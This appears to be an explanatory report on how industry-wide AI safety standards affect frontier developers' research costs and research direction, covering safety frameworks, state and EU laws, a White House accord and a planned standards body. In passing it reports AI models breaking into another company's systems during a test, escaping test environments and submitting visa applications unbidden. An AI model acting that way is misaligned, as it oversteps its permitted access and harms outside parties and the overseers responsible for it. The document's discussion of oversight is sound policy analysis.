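# Industry-wide AI safety standards: what they do to firms' research costs and to the direction of their research

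## What an industry-wide safety standard is and what it costs a firm to judge its own research

An industry-wide safety standard is a written rule or guideline on safe research, testing or release that several competing firms adopt, whether or not the law requires it. Nuclear power, car making and many other industries have had such standards for decades. AI developers are only now drawing up theirs, on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, how much risk to accept and who may audit the result. Two effects of these standards are disputed. A common rule might save each firm the expense of working out alone which research is acceptable. It might also change the direction of research, meaning how a firm divides its research budget among lines of work. For AI, the most important division is between safety research, which aims to make systems less likely to cause harm, and research that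 aims to make them more capable.

### The decision about Astra

OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind in August 2026 about Astra, a model it was developing. Its latest tests had shown a jump in the model's hacking ability. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

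The definition comes from OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties named dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises to apply. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. So OpenAI had to decide whether Astra had reached that level and which safeguards had to be in place before training could continue. No outside body could decide this for it. The US government was developing a process for evaluating models before release, but firms that had seen the draft still did not know how long a review would take or what would count as a sufficient national risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

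A firm in this position has to define the risk, and OpenAI had done most of that in advance. Its framework counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework only if five conditions hold, including that the capability could plausibly lead to such harm, that it can be measured, and that the outcome was not possible with the tools of 2021.

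The firm then needs tests. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for writing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company built a new benchmark from 20 serious browser-engine flaws that had become public more recently, and had experts assess the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Tests for other hazards can be slower still. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes trials in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough, timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year.

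A firm can conclude little from a test result until it has chosen a threshold, and thresholds have proved hard to define clearly. Anthropic wrote its own capability levels into a policy and then found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the company unsure whether they had crossed the threshold. It applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, which is a reasonable way to handle doubt but may mean paying for unnecessary protection.

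Lawyers are a further expense. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) treats understanding the European Union's AI Act as a separate job from the engineering that follows.

Waiting probably costs more than any of this. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic also paused some training that summer. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both firms were trying to show caution without slowing so much that they lost customers to a rival.

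Finally, a firm that judges its own research takes the blame if the judgement is wrong. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome. Everyone in that chain works for the company or sits on its board, so if the safeguards fail, OpenAI has no agreed outside criterion to point to. A rival's conduct would not have helped it much either. That same month, while OpenAI was rewriting its framework, Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models so long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

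On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with protections against harmful cyber actions that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger.

### Decision cost and compliance cost

Decision cost is what a firm spends, in staff, tests, legal advice and delay, to judge whether research or a release is acceptable. Compliance cost is what it spends to meet a standard and prove that it has. In the Astra case, the new benchmark and the expert trials were decision costs. The isolated computing environments and automatic monitoring were needed to meet a rule, and would have been compliance costs if an industry body had set that rule. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. The delay was both kinds of cost, because some work stopped while the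 company made its judgment and some stopped because the new environments were not ready.

A standard can lower one of these costs while raising the other. Suppose an industry body gives every developer a test and a threshold, but also requires a third-party audit, which is an inspection by an outside body against stated criteria. The developer no longer has to invent the test, but it now has to pay the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic audit lasting between several weeks and a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one costs $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialised technical checks costs several million dollars a year.

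A safety standard saves a firm money only if it cuts what the firm spends on judging its own research by more than the firm must spend on proving compliance and on safeguards it would not otherwise have bought. A developer that spends $5 million a year on its own tests and judgements, and could cut that to $2 million under the standard, would save money if the audit cost $1 million and the extra safeguards cost $1 million. It would lose money if the extra safeguards cost $3 million. Society might still want the standard in that case, since the safeguards could be worth more to the public than to the firm.

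Much depends on d, which can stay high if the standard's wording is vague. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A developer that signs the code still has to work out how much access is enough and then defend its answer.

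Published estimates of compliance cost vary widely. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites figures for the EU's AI Act of up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), a memo from an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, put the cost for large general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment per model. These estimates may be compatible, because a few hundred thousand euros is a large expense for a small project but a negligible one for a very large training run. Both are forecasts, and the memo predates the final text of the law.

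### Kinds of standard

US government guidance defines standardisation as the "common and repeated use of rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics" for products and the processes behind them. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung use that definition in an essay on standards for advanced AI, and note that most standards probably exist to make products work together or to cut information costs. Safety standards are a subset, and they come in several forms.

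Technical standards specify a product or a test, such as how a system should fail safely or how to measure its robustness. Management standards specify how an organisation should run itself, such as who reviews a risk and what records to keep. Expert committees at international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write both kinds. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) makes nearly the same distinction, between product and process specifications.

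A voluntary code is a list of commitments that firms sign. Firms have a legal reason to sign the EU's voluntary code, because the European Commission accepts adherence to it as a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The code has no penalties of its own. Any fines come from the Act (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025).

A self-regulatory body goes further because it writes rules for its members and may inspect or punish them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning one modelled on the US body that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

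Any of these standards can become legally binding later. American lawmakers often write a reference to an existing private standard into a statute or regulation. The EU tends to pass a general law and then have standards bodies supply the detail. O'Keefe and colleagues think much of future AI regulation will come about in these ways, so they want safety researchers on the committees early. They also list drawbacks, including slow procedures and the risk that industry will capture the committees, since its employees hold so many of the seats.

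A single company's safety framework is not an industry-wide standard, because competitors have not adopted it, but companies' frameworks do resemble one another. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that each policy it covers includes capability thresholds, model evaluations, security against theft and conditions for halting development. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five conditions and that some of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Such imitation may already lower decision costs a little, even without a common standard.

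### Rules for research and rules for release

Most AI standards so far cover how to test a finished or nearly finished model and the conditions for releasing it. Rules on how to conduct research are rarer. OpenAI's framework includes both kinds of rule. At its lower threshold, High, the company must have the main safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model to the public, although security controls apply earlier. At the higher threshold, Critical, it must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

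The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent it.

Cihon offers an economic reason for the gap. Firms have a motive to adopt product standards because customers and trading partners can ask for a certificate before they buy. Experiments aren't sold, so firms lack this motive to adopt standards for them. He concludes that market forces are too weak to spread standards for fundamental research, and that researchers and outside groups would have to push for them.

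### Why firms may do too little safety research

When a firm's activity harms people who have no say in it and receive no payment, economists call the harm an externality. Suppose an AI accident would cost society $200 billion, and the developer would bear a tenth of that through lawsuits and lost customers. A research project that cut the probability of the accident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $200 million to society but only $20 million to the developer. If the project costs $50 million, a profit-seeking firm will turn it down. In general, such a firm pays for the work only if the cost is less than the harm it would bear multiplied by the reduction in probability.

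Knowledge spillover is a separate problem. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, describe the usual pattern, in which the first inventor pays the fixed cost of a discovery and others copy it or build on it for less. If a developer publishes a better way to detect deception in models, it has paid for the research, but its rivals can also use it to make their models safer.

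Spillovers also discourage capability research, so they explain a general shortage of research better than a tilt away from safety. The externality must therefore account for most of that tilt. Competition may add to it through a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety effort because its rivals may do the same.

The shortage may be smaller than this suggests. Customers want models that follow instructions, and Bryan and Teodoridis point out that more controllable AI may emerge as a by-product of competition over tasks such as writing code. They also cite work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which tougher competition makes a safer but slightly worse product harder to sell, but also reduces the profit a firm gives up by behaving well. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger for AI.

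### How a change of direction would show up

If a standard moved research toward safety, the share of research resources going to safety would rise. An increase in the total resources going to safety would be weak evidence, because nearly everything in the industry is growing. Budgets would be the most direct evidence, if firms published how they divide them between safety and other research.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and rotated some researchers out of model training into safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. These moves are weak evidence of a lasting change in research, because Anthropic made them temporarily and on its own initiative, and much of the work was engineering to protect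 computer systems.

Computing power needs similar care, because the computing that OpenAI uses for monitoring runs an existing safeguard rather than research into better ones. It is more telling that OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads into the new secure environments first, which gave safety experiments priority for resuming under a strict rule.

Papers are the easiest research output to count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classified 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI (20%) as safety and reliability work, compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%), between January 2020 and March 2025. The corporate papers clustered in testing and in alignment (getting models to behave as intended), and few covered risks after deployment. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which looked at mainstream AI venues and three ethics venues, found that safety grew from 0.5%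 of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The two studies sort papers differently, so their percentages are not comparable. Neither can show whether standards affected the trend, and paper counts overstate a firm's focus on safety if it keeps its capability research secret.

Patents can undercount safety research, because a firm that wants its safety methods to spread may never patent them. They are most useful where examiners already sort inventions by purpose and a standard has a clear starting date, so that patents from before and after that date can be compared.

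### Four views

Opinion on what common standards do to research divides roughly into four camps.

- Common standards save each firm the cost of deciding alone, which is the case the European Commission makes when it promises signatories of its code less paperwork and more legal certainty.
- Common standards move private research toward safety, for instance by shifting "funding away from opaque, insecure, and unsafe methods", as Cihon hopes.
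- Common standards burden smaller firms and slow research, and early ones can tie an industry to inferior technology, as Bryan and Teodoridis say happened when American regulators favoured "proven" reactor designs in the 1960s.
- Voluntary standards change little at the frontier, or make safety worse by giving false comfort, and a comment under O’Keefe and colleagues' essay, apparently by Cihon himself, concedes part of this in saying that standards raise the safety floor (the minimum required of everyone) but struggle to influence the leading firms.

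These camps disagree mostly about facts. They dispute whether shared guidance reduces what a firm spends on reaching a decision, or whether the firm spends the same money on interpreting the guidance. They also dispute whether a new standard leads firms to fund more safety research or only more testing and paperwork, and whether members will obey a body that cannot punish them. There is also a legal question about how far competitors may agree to limit their research before the agreement breaks antitrust law.

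## The common standards AI developers face at the end of 2026

A frontier developer that works in both the United States and Europe now faces about ten common standards. California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act already carry financial penalties, and New York's law will too from 1 January 2027. The others are voluntary, unfinished or still before Congress. In the table below, "research" means anything a firm does with a model before release, including training, internal tests and use by its own staff.

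| Text and status | Who wrote it | Whom it covers | What it requires of research | Who checks | On a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | California's legislature | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | A published policy that includes risks from internal use | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
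| RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | New York's legislature | Much the same firms | Much the same policy | New office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, with fines possible since August 2026 | EU lawmakers (Act); independent experts (code) | General-purpose models; safety duties mainly above 10²⁵ operations | Risk checks during training; a halt if the firm finds the risk unacceptable | The European Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
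| Executive order, June 2026 | White House | Models that the National Security Agency designates | Nothing binding | Federal agencies | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | White House and six firms | The six signatories | Controls and monitoring during training | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No penalty |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | Undecided; the plans centre on tests before release | Auditors that it certifies, perhaps its own testers | Undecided |
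| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Representative Lori Trahan | Advanced models | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verifiers under a new federal regulator | Government could block a dangerous model |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments, with firms | 20 signatories | No development if the firm cannot keep risk below its own limits | No common inspector | No penalty |
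| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Member firms | Members that choose to use it | Advice on how to test | No inspector | No penalty |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | International expert committees | Any organisation that wants a certificate | A documented process for managing risk | Certification bodies | Loss of the certificate |

### State laws

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover models that only the developer's own staff use, so the law applies to some research as well as to releases.

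California's legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far lower than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's own framework.

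The law does not forbid developers to work on a model that might meet that threshold. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a firm that breaks its own framework, makes a false statement about its risks or fails to report an incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. One reportable incident that matters a good deal to researchers is a model deceiving its developer to evade its controls, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use.

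SB 53 has no audit requirement. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published about a year after the law passed, argues that how California implements it will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's text. The amended law keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, 72 hours, and sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

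In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress base a federal framework on these two laws and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, and that the framework then override state laws. Khan (2026) analyzed the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She found that the state laws, the EU code and the federal voluntary commitments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. This can raise decision cost, because a developer may have to judge one event several times. If a model escapes a test environment and damages someone's systems, the firm must decide separately under California, New York and EU rules whether to report the event and by what deadline.

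### The European code and the missing standards

The safety and security chapter, one of three in the EU's code of practice, is for models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to analyse four dangers for each such model: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

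The chapter covers more of the research process than the American state laws do. Signatories carry out lighter evaluations at trigger points during development, which they may define by training compute, date or stage of work. For each danger, they set measurable risk tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it is not, they agree to stop developing, selling or using the model until it is.

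The firm defines the tiers itself but has to justify them in documents it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or recall them, and impose fines. This is the only regime now in force that lets an outside authority review a firm's judgement about acceptable risk and tell the firm to change it. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A firm that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

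The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but this exemption helps frontier developers less than its wording suggests. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and the systemic-risk duties apply from then on. The main training run for a commercial model is therefore not exempt, though a small experiment on a new training method probably is.

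Lawmakers meant the code to serve until European standards bodies had written a harmonised standard, a technical text that the Commission formally recognises. A firm that follows such a standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duties. The two bodies in charge, CEN and CENELEC, have concentrated on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices rather than on frontier models, so the code remains frontier developers' main guide to what the Act demands. The bodies also missed their original 2025 deadline, and their draft on quality management went out for public comment only in October 2025. The delay helped push the EU to reopen its timetable, and PPC Land (2026) mentions a May 2026 agreement on the high-risk deadlines.

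### Federal testing and the bills in Congress

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. According to PPC Land, the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using classified benchmarks of hacking ability that the Treasury and the security agencies had 60 days to develop. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance.

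The order therefore concerns release, though a developer can ask during development whether a model is likely to qualify. The answer is hard to predict because the benchmarks are secret and the government has not published the accompanying testing framework. Research managers therefore cannot plan projects around the threshold. The benchmarks also cover only cyber ability, so they offer no guidance on biology experiments.

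It is unclear whether the scheme is still voluntary in practice. Craig McDonogh, the founder of an advisory firm, expects companies that do little testing to decline to take part and face no consequences, according to PPC Land. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that a bill requiring approval before every release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the government can already block releases in practice, without a published rule for doing so.

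The bill they meant is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three serious proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would rely on independent verification organisations for testing and set no binding federal safety standards. Because Congress would leave the substance to the verifiers, their methods would matter a great deal.

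The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would govern research most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies' own staff could use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capability or the resources that go into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They say the draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

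None of these bills is law. Any that Congress does not pass before the new session opens in January will need a fresh introduction.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

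The document runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from breaking into systems.
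- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The mention of training matters because three of the six signatories had disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments. A firm that takes the first layer seriously has to control its experiments as well as its products.

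But the accord contains no number that a researcher could test a model against, and no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both told reporters it was a start.

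The accord originally had no dates either, but the firms accepted some deadlines on 3 December, when they met the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December 2026 each firm is to form its internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

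The firms will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because an auditor needs criteria. The standards will also be internal to each firm. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to monitoring alignment "around critical areas". The government has not fully defined those areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which summarises American reporting. The six companies could therefore write different minimum standards and all pass their audits. But the accord also commits them to regular meetings on standards and best practice, so their standards may converge.

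The task force has pressed harder on incidents than on research. In October it warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification or poor corrective action, and its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of its vice chairs is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other early warnings. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability", and did not discuss new rules. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it has 120 days from 15 October to settle how the government should handle the technology, which takes it to mid-February 2027.

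### The planned Standards Authority

The self-regulatory body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be more ambitious than the accord. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before the public could use them. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' regulator, which can fine or expel its members. The Straits Times reported that he expected most of the money to come from industry, because the organisation would need expensive technical staff and a great deal of computing power.

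The three firms were already discussing the idea when Amodei called publicly for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They had first wanted a body under federal oversight, as FINRA is under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House drafted an executive order along those lines, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a summary of the original American report for Chinese readers, adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

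The firms decided to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), published in late September. Their planned body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify outside auditors, and specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made. The last of these could help research managers most, since much of what they have to interpret is vague promises.

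In September, the working group still had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or leave them to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members thought too small for the task. It had not settled the membership rules either. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the first round was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American firms of forming a "cartel", which raised an antitrust issue as well as a commercial one. The founders had not said how they would punish a member that broke the rules.

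They hoped to launch the authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December there was no sign that it had opened, and a manager planning next year's experiments has nothing from it to consult.

### Older commitments and guidance

The 2024 Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise about research that AI firms have made jointly. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, and the twenty include firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk, and to assess risks before and during training as well as before release. In the extreme case, each promised not to develop a model at all if the company could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

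Under the commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, though it is encouraged to take advice from outsiders, including its home government. No common inspector compares the thresholds or checks whether a firm has crossed one. The commitments did give the industry a shared format, and both the EU code and SB 53 later required something similar.

The Frontier Model Forum is closer to a technical society than a regulator. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members do not have to follow its guidance on designing tests, such as the trials with novices in biology, but it can save them some work in building their own tests.

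ISO/IEC 42001 is a general management standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier developer. A certification body can audit a firm against it, checking that the firm assesses risks, assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects mistakes. The standard requires the firm to set its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a firm has a process for rejecting unacceptable risks, but poor evidence of which risks it would reject.

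AI developers keep signing new texts of this kind. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "human-centred" AI, in early December 2026. According to the same article, the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles after a meeting with King Charles III.

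### May we do this work?

Suppose a research manager at a large developer wants to let an unreleased model rewrite its own training code for a week with little human supervision, and asks whether that is acceptable.

Developers can tell quite precisely whether the standards apply to them. SB 53 imposes its full set of duties on a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. These thresholds are easy to check, but they measure the size of the model and the company, while the danger of an experiment depends on other things.

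If it goes wrong, the state laws also give her deadlines and definitions for incident reports. Ordinary law applies too. Duball notes that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-access statute. Developers might learn more about the limits of internal testing from a ruling in that case than from any of the voluntary texts.

The standards mostly give her procedures for the experiment itself. California requires her company to have a policy on the risks of internal use and to follow it. The EU code requires an assessment of loss of control, against a tier that her company has defined. The Seoul commitments refer her to the company's own thresholds, and the accord requires monitoring during training in areas that nobody has fully specified. The federal benchmarks might settle a question about hacking ability, but only for someone with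 access to them. In each case her own firm makes the judgement, although under the EU code the AI Office may later reject it.

Part of the reason is scientific. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Even for cyber and biological risks, where tests exist, developers and governments have not agreed on how to evaluate them. A legislature can order a firm to stay below a threshold, but the order won't achieve much until someone knows how to measure whether the firm has complied. Khan also notes that the yearly audit in OpenAI's proposal would test compliance with the developer's own framework, so a firm with a lax framework could pass.

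These texts still narrow the manager's choice. She can't skip the assessment, and in California and Europe her company can't quietly ignore the limits it has written down. The texts also list dangers for her to consider, and those from the Frontier Model Forum give some advice on testing for them. She has to look in her own company's safety framework for the line between acceptable and unacceptable research. The SAFE AI Act is the only proposal now in Congress that would let the government draw that line for an experiment like hers, and that power would probably not take effect before mid-2028.

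## The case that common standards save each firm the cost of deciding alone

Under today's standards, research managers mostly have to rely on their own company's policy, so each frontier developer pays separately to answer much the same questions. Supporters of common standards see this as waste. They think firms could share the cost of designing tests, find out what is acceptable before committing money, and spend less on defending their decisions afterwards.

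Cihon made an early version of this case for AI standards in his 2019 report. He mainly wanted standards to spread safer practices and build trust between rival laboratories and states, but he also expected them to make development more efficient. International standards had a record of eliminating duplicated effort in other industries. A firm can design a standard review process once and reuse it for every new product. A multinational that must obey a strict rule in one large market often follows it everywhere, because one set of procedures is cheaper to run than several.

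He did not estimate how much AI developers would save. When he posted a summary online, *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, a reader asked for past examples of technical standards that had prevented harm cheaply and that most firms had followed. One reply suggested energy-efficiency standards. Without good estimates for AI, invented numbers are the easiest way to follow the argument.

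### Sharing the cost of a test

Suppose five firms each spend $20 million to build a test and choose a threshold for the same risk, or $100 million in all. If a common standard cost $30 million to write, and each firm spent another $4 million adapting it to its own models, the total would be $50 million. If the firms split the writing cost equally, each would pay $10 million, half of what it pays alone.

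No single firm would write the standard for everyone, because that would cost it $34 million, more than the $20 million it would spend on a private test. Two firms that shared the work would pay $19 million each, saving only $1 million apiece. Ten firms would pay $7 million each, saving $13 million apiece, but somebody has to bring them together and stop them from waiting for others to pay.

Industry bodies are the obvious candidates to set common standards. In *Frontier Model Forum*, Google's 2023 announcement of one such body, the four founding companies promised to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, goes further by proposing an organisation that would guide how developers identify and reduce risks, and check their security practices before a public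 release.

An insurer might also pay for a shared test. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next to it, but the owner has no financial reason to care about that. An insurer that covers most of the street does, because it would have to pay if a fire spread. By the same logic, an insurer that covered several AI developers could gain from funding a test that they all used.

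The five-firm example assumes that nobody has built the test yet. The largest developers already have tests for biological and cyber risks, and they can't recover what they spent on them. They would save money on tests for new risks and on replacements for old tests. OpenAI's new hacking benchmark for Astra was one such replacement. If five firms had to replace a test like that every year, sharing the work would save them $50 million a year, as long as the standards body could keep up.

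### Knowing the answer before spending the money

Suppose a line of research costs a firm $100 million. It returns $160 million if regulators later judge the work acceptable and nothing if they bar it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A firm that invests before knowing the decision gets back $80 million on average, a loss of $20 million. If regulators issue guidance first, the firm invests only when they will allow the work. Half the time it makes a $60 million profit and half the time it spends nothing, for an average gain of $30 million.

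Without guidance, the firm would stay out and earn nothing, so the guidance is worth $30 million to it. A clear prohibition is also useful, since it saves the firm from wasting $100 million.

Guidance is worth less when the answer is fairly predictable. With a 90% chance of approval, the firm would invest anyway and expect to gain $44 million. Guidance would raise that to $54 million. It is also worth less if the firm can reuse what it bought. If the firm could recover $70 million after a ban, investing without guidance at a 50% chance of approval would earn $15 million on average, and guidance would add only $15 million. An AI developer can move its chips and staff to another project, but it can't recover the months it spent on a training run.

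American developers currently face uncertainty of this kind. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A firm that doesn't know the criteria has to guess its chance of approval. OpenAI still lifted the hold on its largest planned training run that month, so it presumably thought approval likely or expected very large returns. The uncertainty may do more to discourage smaller and more unusual projects, but research that firms never start is hard to count.

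This mechanism does not in itself favour safety. In the example, the firm would have skipped the project without guidance, but with guidance it pursues the project half the time. Cihon expected greater efficiency to draw more money into AI research, and he knew that some people feared this would speed up a race between laboratories. He answered that standards could also require safety practices, with some means of enforcement, and help rivals trust one another.

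### Evidence of reasonable care

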